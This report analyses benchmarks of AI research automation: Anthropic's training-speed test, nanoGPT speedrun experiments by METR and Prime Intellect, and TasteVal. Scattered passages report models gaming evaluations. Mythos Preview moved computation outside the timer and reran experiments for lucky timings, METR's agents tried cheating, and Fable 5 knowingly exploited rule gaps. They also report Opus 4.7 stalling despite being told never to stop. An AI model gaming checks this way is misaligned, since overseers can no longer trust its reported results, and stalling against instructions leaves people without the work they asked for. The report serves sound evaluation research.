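Until recently, Anthropic tested new Claude models on a task much like the one Karpathy gave Autoresearch. Each model received code that trains a small language model and had to make the code run as fast as possible. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The company says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

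### How the test works

Claude works as an agent, which means it rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Each new version must pass the same correctness checks, which should stop Claude from gaining speed by skipping part of the job. The small model trains on a CPU, the general-purpose processor found in any computer, rather than on the AI chips that companies use for large models.

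If the original code takes 60 seconds and Claude's fastest valid version takes 3 seconds, the attempt scores 20×. Anthropic averages the scores of many attempts, about 30 per model in the latest round, according to the Claude Mythos 5 system card. A system card is the report on abilities and risks that the company publishes with a new model.

Anthropic describes the task in only a few lines, without saying how long Claude may work or which changes made the code faster. It says only that many improvements are possible and that their effects vary widely. On a CPU, an engineer would normally start by spreading the work over all the processor's cores, applying each instruction to several numbers at once, and moving data in and out of memory less often. Changes like these make the same calculation run faster, as AlphaEvolve's tiling rule did, but do not help a model learn more from each batch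 of text.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card reports that the model cheated in some attempts. It found a function that the clock did not cover and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the attempts that failed validation, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts.

Luck can also raise a score, because only the fastest valid time counts. During a different optimisation job, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with unchanged code, to get a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best when the typical time was about 7.58. This 1.4% gain is far too small to explain much of a 52-fold speedup.

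### Scores from Opus 4 to Opus 5

In June 2026 Anthropic found a bug that had affected every earlier run. The test had used virtual machines with several types of processor, and the speedup depended partly on which type a run used. For instance, code that spreads its work over many cores gains most on a processor with many cores. Anthropic then repeated the test on a single type of processor.

| Model | Score in its own system card | June 2026 re-run |
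|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Opus 4.6 | 34× | 30.75× |
| Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 60.81× |
| Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 69.61× |
| Opus 5 | 68.54× | none |

On the fixed hardware, the speedup rises from about 4× to 61×, instead of from 3× to 52×. Mythos Preview's speedup is 15 times Opus 4's, compared with 17 times in the original figures, so the trend does not depend on the bug. The individual scores are less reliable. When Anthropic published the re-run, it listed Mythos Preview's earlier score as 42.42×, but the model's system card gives 51.91×. Anthropic did not explain the difference.

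Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The score of 69.61× therefore describes what Fable 5 could do on this task if the safeguards did not interfere.

Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7, which had reached 50.67× in the re-run. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. So the average depends on how long a model keeps trying as well as how well it programs. It can also hide good attempts by weak models. In May 2025, the best runs of both Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 had already passed 4×, according to a chart in the Claude 4 system card.

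### Why the multiple depends on the starting code

Suppose the original program takes 104 seconds, and the fastest version anyone can write takes two. An agent that finds this version scores 52×. If an engineer had already cut the original to 26 seconds, the agent could write the same final program and score only 13×. Starting from a program that takes four seconds, it would score 2×. The agent's final code is equally good in all three cases, and the scores differ only because of the amount of waste in the starting code.

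Anthropic has since run an experiment of this kind, adding for Opus 5 a harder version of the test that starts from already optimised code and uses a more neutral prompt. The Claude Opus 5 system card gives scores of 14.19× for Opus 5 and 8.36× for Mythos 5, compared with almost 70× for both on the original version. If the optimised code is the experts' own 4× solution, as seems likely, Opus 5's programs ran about 57 times faster than the original slow code. Most of the drop in Opus 5's score, from 68.54× to 14.19×, would then come from the better starting point.

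For the same reason, Anthropic warns readers not to treat the multiple as a real-world training speedup. A 52-fold speedup would cut a 100-day training run for a large Claude model to less than two days, and Anthropic does not claim that Mythos Preview can do this. Its engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains its large models, because every wasted hour on thousands of chips costs a lot of money. Large runs also involve problems that don't arise when training a small model on one CPU, such as moving data between chips and recovering when one of them fails.

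AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training better indicates how much improvement is left after experts have optimized the training. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, also starts from code that people have spent a long time improving.

### How solid is the human figure?

Anthropic says experts wrote the reference solution behind the 4× figure. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card equates this speedup with four to eight hours of human effort, which looks more like an estimate than a timed result. Anthropic does not say how many people worked on the solution, how experienced they were with this kind of code, or how much faster another expert might have been. It kept the human figure at 4× after fixing the hardware bug, without reporting a new measurement of the reference solution.

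For the harder version, Anthropic again equates a 4× speedup with four to eight hours of work. The starting code is already optimised, so an expert should take longer to speed it up by the same factor. This is another reason to treat the hours as approximate.

The system card that reports Mythos Preview's 52× speedup also includes a biology test with a much stronger human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics had given 57 people a problem in designing RNA sequences and told them to spend at most two to three hours on it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same problem, with a two-hour budget for running tools. The model's average score was in the top quarter of the human scores but did not beat the best one. The training-speed result can't be ranked this way because Anthropic has not published a distribution of human results for that test.

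Even with a perfect baseline, 52× against 4× would not mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times as skilled as an expert. The size of its lead depends on how the two programs are compared, and none of the comparisons here measures skill. In the example above, the original program takes 104 seconds, the expert's version 26 and the agent's two. The agent's version is 13 times as fast as the expert's, but the agent removed only 31% more running time, 102 seconds against 78. The expert doubled the speed twice and the agent about 5.7 times, which makes the agent's lead nearly threefold by that count.

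Speedups multiply, so a few more good ideas can make the total speedup very large. In Anthropic's kernel task, a model tries to speed up a small piece of code. The company estimates that an expert makes the code four times faster in one hour, 200 times faster in eight hours and 300 times faster in 40. The same expert's speedup is 50 times larger after eight hours than after one, so the ratio between two speedups can greatly overstate the difference in skill.

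Anthropic gives no human estimate beyond eight hours for the training-speed test. With a full week, an expert might get stuck at 6× or reach 60×, and the published figures give no reason to prefer either guess. The kernel task does have an estimate for a 40-hour week, and the gap between AI and human there is much smaller. Mythos Preview's best result was 399×, a third above the human estimate of 300×.

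Anthropic concludes that in this kind of work Claude went from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year". The evidence supports the narrower claim that, on a small program with a clear measure of success, Claude's average result is now far better than what Anthropic thinks an expert would achieve in a working day. It is unknown whether that result is better than what the best engineers could achieve with more time.

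### The other tasks in the suite

The training-speed test belongs to a set of tasks for which Anthropic estimated how long an expert would need:

| Task | Human reference | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup, best run | 300× in 40 hours | 399× | 431× | 449× |
| Error in forecasting a time series (lower is better) | 5.3 in 40 hours | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.68 |
| Score for training a four-legged robot to move | 12 in 4 hours | 30.9 | 29.5 | 31.3 |
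| Share of complex tests that a new compiler passes | 90% in 40 hours | 77% | 85% | 81% |

A compiler translates code into a form a computer can run. In this task, the model must write one for a new and unusual language, given only a specification and some test cases. Opus 4 scored only 9% on the complex tests in May 2025, and no Claude model has reached 90%. The task leaves less room for a huge score than the speed tests do, because a compiler that handles most programs correctly still fails the others.

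Newer models do not always do better. Opus 5 has the best kernel result, but its forecasts are worse than Mythos Preview's and fall short of the human benchmark. The software around a model can also matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard setup, just below the eight-hour human figure, and 427 times faster with an experimental setup, well above the 40-hour human figure.

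### What the test can still measure

Anthropic built these tasks to rule out a capability that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required it to check for: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. A model that could not match an expert on a small, well-defined program probably could not do that job. In May 2025, Opus 4 averaged a 3× speedup, below the expert's 4×, and Anthropic used this as part of its case that the model was still below the threshold.

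Passing the tasks proves much less about whether a model can do a researcher's job than failing them did, because the job also includes choosing problems, working for weeks on vague instructions and noticing when a result makes no sense. When Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the tasks were no longer useful as evidence and that it would stop using them. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to rule anything out.

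Anthropic nevertheless kept reporting the scores so that readers could compare models. It now bases its decisions about risk mainly on how Claude performs in the company's daily work, and it judged from this that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The threshold has also changed, and a test that uses a small program on one CPU gives little evidence of whether a model crosses it. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's overall progress.

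The original version of the test can no longer separate the strongest models. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ by less than 2% on it, while on the harder version Opus 5's speedup is 70% larger than Mythos 5's. The harder version could remain useful for a while, but Anthropic would need new human results on it to measure how far ahead of experts the models are.

In September 2026 Anthropic did not run any of these tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had passed the human baselines on many of them. There also appears to be no published training-speed score for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The Claude Mythos 5.1 system card instead gives results from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of real faults that Anthropic's engineers once solved. The model is given the code, logs and internal messages that were available at the time. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. Diagnosing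 these faults is closer to everyday research engineering than speeding up a program deliberately left slow, but another AI model has to grade the answers, whereas the training-speed test only required timing the program.

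## The nanoGPT speedrun: agents against two years of human records

Unlike Anthropic's test, the nanoGPT speedrun gives agents a program that contestants have been speeding up for two years. Every improvement is on record, so we can roughly estimate how much working time each one took.

### From 45 minutes to 86 seconds

The contest began with a model of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants train on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with eight H100 chips, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on text kept out of training in the shortest time. At that loss the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e^(−3.28), or one in 27. Contestants can change the model's design, the optimiser, the kernels and the training schedule, but must keep the same chips and target.

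Andrej Karpathy's code from early 2024 took 45 minutes. By January 2025 contributors had cut the time to three minutes, where it stayed until July. Over the next three months it fell to two minutes and 20 seconds, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. By March 2026, according to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records and the time was down to one minute and 26 seconds. That is 31 times faster than Karpathy's code, and it reduces the compute from six H100-hours to about 0.19.

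Run times on two nodes of the same type can differ by more than the improvement in a new record, so the maintainers compare each entry with a fresh run of the previous record. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the next contributor measured it at 86.74 seconds and the improved version at 86.22. The maintainer checked the 0.52-second difference and subtracted it from the official time to get a new record of 85.58 seconds.

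A METR researcher, working with Claude, sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a speedup of 6.7×, adapted techniques for 3.0× and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6×, which multiply to the total of about 31×. Most of the directly borrowed techniques came early. Record 12, for instance, made training 30% faster mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing attention code. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea invented in the contest, compared with a third of those since January 2025, because by then contributors had used up most of what they could borrow.

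### Muon

The one early invention was Muon, an optimiser introduced with the third record. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, and at each training step the optimiser adds an update to each matrix. An update can be split into directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A few directions tend to be much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary optimiser mostly moves the parameters along those few. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before it applies the update.

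Calculating the directions exactly would take too long at every step. Muon instead scales the update so that no strength is above 1 and then repeatedly applies a polynomial, such as

x → 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵.

This leaves a strength of 1 unchanged and pushes smaller ones towards 1. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00. The same polynomial works on the whole matrix at once, using only matrix multiplications and additions, which AI chips do very quickly. Mathematicians call this type of calculation a Newton–Schulz iteration.

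The Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model. This is the best evidence that the contest can produce methods that matter for real AI R&D. But Muon is the only one of the 77 records that METR classed as a breakthrough, and many of the others probably help only when training a small model to a fixed target.

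### The first records by agents

In June 2025, Miller, Mac Aodha and colleagues tested whether agents could reproduce improvements that people had already made. They turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent received the code for one record and had to match the next record, sometimes with hints, which ranged from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. Agents struggled even with detailed hints.

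Within a year, agents were setting records of their own. Four of the 77 list an AI agent alongside a human co-author:

- Hiverge improved how the eight chips share the work, and the connections that skip over layers of the model.
- Locus, from the company Intology, merged several operations into one kernel for calculating the loss.
- Aster changed how a kernel reads and writes memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI, adjusted the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

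METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, meaning that they involved tuning, using a library or adapting a known idea rather than inventing something new. But METR points out that four recent human records picked at random might look similar, so this is weak evidence that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. The teams had built these agents specially for research and optimisation, and did not disclose how much computing the agents used, how many attempts failed or how much the human co-authors steered the agents.

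### Why agents lead on small budgets

An older METR benchmark, RE-Bench (2024), had already compared agents and people at different time budgets. 61 human experts attempted its seven research-engineering tasks for eight hours at a time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Today's models would score much higher than the 2024 models those agents used, but agents still start fast and people still overtake them when given more time.

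METR explains this shape with the apple-picking model, in which improvements are like apples on a tree and an agent can reach only the low ones. In this model, running an agent twice doesn't give twice the improvement, even if the agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and 20 of them hang low. A person can pick any apple for $100, while the agent can pick only the low ones, for $25 each. With $500, the agent picks all 20 low apples and the person picks five. With $2,000, the person also picks 20. With $5,000, the person picks 50 but the agent still picks 20, and running it again adds nothing because it can't reach the remaining apples.

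Under the model, earlier human work also should not make agents less useful relative to people. If people have picked half the apples, high and low alike, a fifth of the remaining ones still hang low. But earlier work by agents removes exactly the apples that the next agent could have reached. Researchers therefore have to count earlier human and agent work on the same program separately, which is hard when people use AI assistants without saying so.

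METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which money spent on the agent and on human experts buys the same improvement. In the example, this is $2,000. A laboratory would save somewhat less, $1,500, because it would stop the agent after spending $500 on 20 apples that would have cost $2,000 by hand, then pay people for the rest.

An expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. METR expects that this will eventually stop being true, and the two curves will then never cross. If that happened across all of frontier AI R&D, it would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions.

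### What a 1% speedup costs people

METR chose the speedrun for its first measurement of the horizon, in July 2026. To get the human curve, it asked two of the contest's most successful contributors how long they had spent on six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster. Their answers ranged from five to 40 hours per record and added up to 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each 1% of speedup. Most of the time had gone into ideas that failed. One contributor spent three days on a list of about 30 ideas, and only one worked, a new form of attention that saved 3.1%.

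METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the hours behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. Claude's figures came to about ten hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records METR could check. Correcting for this raised the estimate to about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The cost of a 1% speedup had stayed almost constant while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR found this surprising because one would expect improvements to become harder to find. The contributors said that good ideas had become scarcer, but their tools and intuition had improved. Before 2025, when most ideas came from published research, a 1% speedup had cost only about $200.

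The true figure could be a good deal higher than $2,500, because METR left out the roughly 500 hours of thinking and chatting about the contest that one of the two contributors reported over the year. That comes to about 28 hours for each of that contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two reported for the work itself. METR also left out the cost of computing, but that was small. Each of the two had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas.

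### What the same money buys from an agent

For the other curve, METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve record 78, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once. METR redesigned the task several times before the final runs because agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions. In the final version, the agent could not change the timer or report its own loss, and a check at the start confirmed that the nanoGPT model was untrained.

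The agents made less progress than their logged scores suggested. Both the time and the final loss vary from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of variants and keeps the best score will appear to improve even if none of the variants is better. METR therefore reran the promising variants at least 40 times each. All the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were noise, and their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

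Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a 4% improvement, or 1% for every $2,500. Opus 4.8 and humans would be even at $3,300 of spending, where each would have improved the record by 1.3%.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of GPT-5.5 | Horizon of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
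| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

As the table shows, the horizon depends heavily on the human estimate, but the improvement is small whichever estimate is used. METR's setup was also wasteful because the agents had all those chips available the whole time, so experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper setup would move the agents' curves to the left, but METR doubts it would have led to larger speedups.

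The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but those ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which it found by timing each part of a training step. Another good idea was Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, which gave a larger share of the steps to the last stage, when the model being trained reads longer passages. One rejected idea was to stop training as soon as the loss touched 3.28, which works only because the target is exactly 3.28. The maintainer described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings.

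METR had tried starting from a much older record, number 12, but discarded those results because Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and then used ideas from later records, which it must have seen in training. When METR asked about records after number 78, no model could name any. The small gains from record 78 are therefore better evidence of what agents can discover than larger gains from an older record would have been.

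At least one company has done better on the main contest. On 11 June 2026 Recursive, Richard Socher's start-up, announced in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* that its automated research system had beaten the record. The time fell from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, or to 77.34 according to a post by Wang (2026). That is an improvement of about 3%, twice what Opus 4.8 achieved for METR, and from a faster starting point. At METR's rate, an improvement of this size would have taken people about 45 hours. Recursive had built its system for this type of work, whereas METR ran general models in a fairly simple setup, so some of the difference may come from the software around the model.

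### The optimiser track

A separate track of the speedrun ranks entries by how few training steps they need to reach a loss of 3.28, not by how long they take. The model, data and batches stay fixed, and contestants may change only the optimiser and a few related choices, such as the learning rate and the parameters' starting values. An optimiser that halved the number of steps but made each one three times slower would win on this track despite being too slow to win on the main one.

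Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing and trains open models, ran two agents on this track for two weeks in the spring. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. The agents could read the contest's public records and proposals. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

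Those results depended heavily on people. The agents built on methods that contributors had just published, and they kept improving only as long as new human records kept arriving. Opus 4.7 found one key method, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, only because the team had to restart it and it then looked at the latest proposals. The team intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Opus repeatedly declared that it had exhausted every option and waited for instructions, once for two and a half hours, although it had been told never to stop. When the team required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

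### Fable 5's 564 steps

In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a larger experiment without that help. Its 153 runs covered 18 models, and each run had eight H200s and no internet access. The agents received a well-tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps, and they knew only that something better existed. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, in an entry still awaiting review.

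To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points and reach an average loss below 3.27859, rather than 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a method that only just reached 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. The margin can be this small because the loss varies little between runs.

Claude Fable 5 got furthest, at 2,726 steps. The distance from the baseline to the human record is 3,290 − 2,600 = 690 steps, and Fable 5 covered 3,290 − 2,726 = 564 of them, so it closed

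564 / 690 = 81.7%

of the gap. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results as they stood on 20 August 2026, including these:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
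| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

Part of Fable 5's lead comes from its longer run. After one day it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, and two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the first day doesn't show which of the two is better. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the table shows each model's best attempt rather than its average. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to luck, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect gave all models the same time, number of experiments or amount of output.

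Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and 284 over the next seven or eight days. Its returns diminished quickly, as the apple-picking model predicts, but it was still finding savings. In METR's runs, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 got stuck almost immediately.

Fable 5 closed four fifths of the gap here, while Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% for METR. Fable 5 is a stronger model, but the starting points matter more. METR's agents had to improve on the best program anyone had, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the record, on a track where people had already shown that a fifth of the steps could be cut. Opus 4.8 itself closed 39% of this gap. Fable 5 was therefore mostly catching up with people, and it finished 126 steps short of their record. In May, a weaker model that had the public records to build on beat the human record, but only by 2% and only for a while.

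Agents did much worse at catching up with human progress in Intology's NanoGPT-Bench. According to Prime Intellect, the benchmark's agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months. Prime Intellect's agents often had longer, and on the optimiser track they had only one part of the training program to work on.

The humans also worked under different conditions. They could read each other's entries and every new paper, while the agents had only what they had learned in training. But each agent had eight chips to itself around the clock, while contributors to the main contest commonly used only one. "Human record" is also a loose label, because some contributors use language models.

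### What separated the strong models from the weak ones

Nearly all the models came up with the same winning ideas, but the weaker models often discarded them. They gave up on a whole family of methods after one bad run, or rejected an idea because their own code crashed. xAI's Grok 4.5 twice discarded a technique that worked for other models because it had made a scaling error. Weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to set a record individually but could have set one together.

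The stronger models treated a failed experiment as evidence only about the recipe they had tested. When the recipe changed, they retried failed ideas and tested whether earlier additions still helped. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had tuned before. Kimi K3 introduced a new way of scaling the updates, then removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because they no longer had any effect. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and one late retest saved it 31 steps.

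Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise in the final loss, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs it went on to discover that the final loss varies a little even with the same random starting point, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This happens because the chips do not always add numbers in the same order. The variation is much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes from the same starting point and detect differences that would otherwise take many more training runs to detect.

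Some agents tested ideas on small simulations before starting a training run. Kimi K3 studied the polynomial used in Muon, whose standard coefficients left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. It found coefficients that, in exact arithmetic, brought them all to within 0.001 of 1. According to the usual description of Muon, this should have been an improvement, but in training the loss rose slightly, from 3.28684 to 3.28895, and Kimi K3 dropped the idea.

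None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and every component of the winning recipes resembles something already published. Prime Intellect had cut off the agents' internet access, partly because agents in earlier experiments had fixated on existing proposals, but it found that doing so made them only slightly more creative. It can't tell whether the models or the contest explain the lack of new methods. The contest rewards many small gains, so an agent has little reason to spend days on an idea that will probably fail. However, human contributors invented the Muon optimizer under the same incentives.

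A small counterexample comes from a related contest, which times how fast a program can learn to classify the small photographs in a collection called CIFAR-10. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, given 100 million tokens each, could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.828 seconds, by introducing a downsampling technique. But it also exploited gaps in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do a lot of regrading to isolate the real speedup. By contrast, Prime Intellect's hourly checks found no cheating, perhaps because the company had already closed the loopholes that agents had used in earlier runs.

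### OpenAI's version of the test

Prime Intellect's table does not include GPT-6 Astra, a later model that OpenAI tested on its own version of the speedrun. OpenAI uses the contest in its system cards as one of several measures of progress towards self-improvement. The agent gets a single H100 and has less than a day, according to Prime Intellect's account of the test for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the original program takes time t₀ and the agent's version takes t, the score is

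(t₀ − t) / t₀,

with a minimum of zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means that it takes 27.62% of the original time and is 3.6 times as fast.

This score understates differences between strong results, while Anthropic's multiples exaggerate them. A fourfold speedup, Anthropic's estimate for an expert in its own test, would score 75%, and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup would score 98%. OpenAI reports that Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol, but its commentary does not compare Astra with the human solution. OpenAI takes the result as a sign that Astra can tune training code and use computing power well, but adds that such a small task does not show that it can design and run training at full scale.

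## TasteVal: choosing experiments better than experts

In the nanoGPT speedrun, an agent must both choose an experiment and code it, so a bad result may come from a bad idea or from a bug. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two skills by letting models choose experiments but not code them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' results with less than half the compute.

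Choosing experiments is part of research taste, the judgment about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and what their results mean. Taste is hard to score because the value of a choice may take years to become clear. An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), had language models rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning and scored them on how well their rankings matched the speed at which the papers had gained citations. But citations also depend on fashion and on the fame of a paper's authors. TasteVal avoids this problem because someone runs each experiment that a model chooses.

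### Separating ideas from code

TasteVal has eight tasks, including fine-tuning a model, making a model resist hostile prompts and selecting pre-training data. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions cannot leak into training data, but they published one that they had decided not to use. The aim is to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The pool is raw web text, full of menus, cookie notices and spam. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is the model's loss averaged over the nine languages. Zulu counts as much as Mandarin, although the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu and about 1.5 billion of Mandarin.

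The model under test plays the Researcher. It describes an experiment in ordinary language, and another agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and describes the next experiment. In the example task, the first experiment might give each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, which would require going through the Zulu text between four and five times.

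The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. It isn't allowed to fill important gaps in a description, interpret the results or suggest what to try next. Two monitoring models check both the Researcher and the Coder for violations. The Researcher sees how each attempt scores on one set of data, but its final result is scored on a second set that it never sees.

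A run ends after 40 H100-hours of compute or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 H100-hours, so a Researcher can study its results for as long as the 120-hour limit allows.

This division of labour might put models at a disadvantage, since they normally write their own code and can inspect it. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs in a separate set of runs. It did about as well as before, at roughly half the cost.

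The human comparison used 24 people with research experience in the area of their task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Each spent four to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. The experts had the same Coder and budgets as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

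This baseline is demanding because it compares the best of about three human attempts with the average of six attempts by a model. The experts had more trouble with the setup. In their best runs, the monitor rejected an average of between five and six experiments per run, mostly because the descriptions left out details, compared with about one every two runs for Opus 5.5. But rejected experiments used none of the computing budget, so the rejections probably affected the experts' time more than their scores.

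### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, or how many times less computing a model needs than the expert to reach the same score. Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours to reach a final score, and the model reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is

40 / 20 = 2×.

For a model that does worse than the expert, the calculation uses the model's final score instead. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10, its multiplier is 10 / 40, or 0.25×. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07×, so the expert would have needed less than three hours to match the score o1 reached in 40.

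Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers with a geometric mean, so equal proportional gains and losses cancel out. A model that scores 4× on one task and 0.25× on another gets an average of 1×, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.125×.

Each run has one chip and performs one experiment at a time. A 2× multiplier therefore means reaching the same result in half the time, and does not show that a laboratory could manage with half as many chips. Extra chips let a researcher run more experiments at once, but each new experiment is most useful when the researcher already knows the result of the last one.

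Once a model passes the expert's best score, a direct comparison shows how soon it did so but ignores everything it achieved afterwards. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human units using other models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the expert. This lets them measure progress beyond the human level, but Opus 5.5's multiplier depends partly on the conversion.

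### Opus 5.5 against the experts

The table shows ten of the results. A final score of 0 matches a deliberately weak solution, and 1 matches the expert's final score.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30× (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72× (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60× (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29× (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
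| Best human attempt | 1.00× | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84× (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28× (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12× (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07× (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03× (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between them. The whole interval for Opus 5.5 is above 1×, so the model very probably beat the baseline on tasks of this kind, but its true advantage could be anywhere from 15% to more than fourfold. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 all include 1×, so any of the three may be no better than the experts. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but its multiplier was almost the same, at 2.25×, when Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out for everyone.

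A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Most of the difference is the expert's salary, at $119 an hour for a median of 67 hours. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could pay for 32 runs by Opus 5.5 and keep the best result. But those runs would use up to 1,280 H100 hours instead of 40. If chips are scarcer than money, the multiplier is a better guide to the model's value than the difference in cost.

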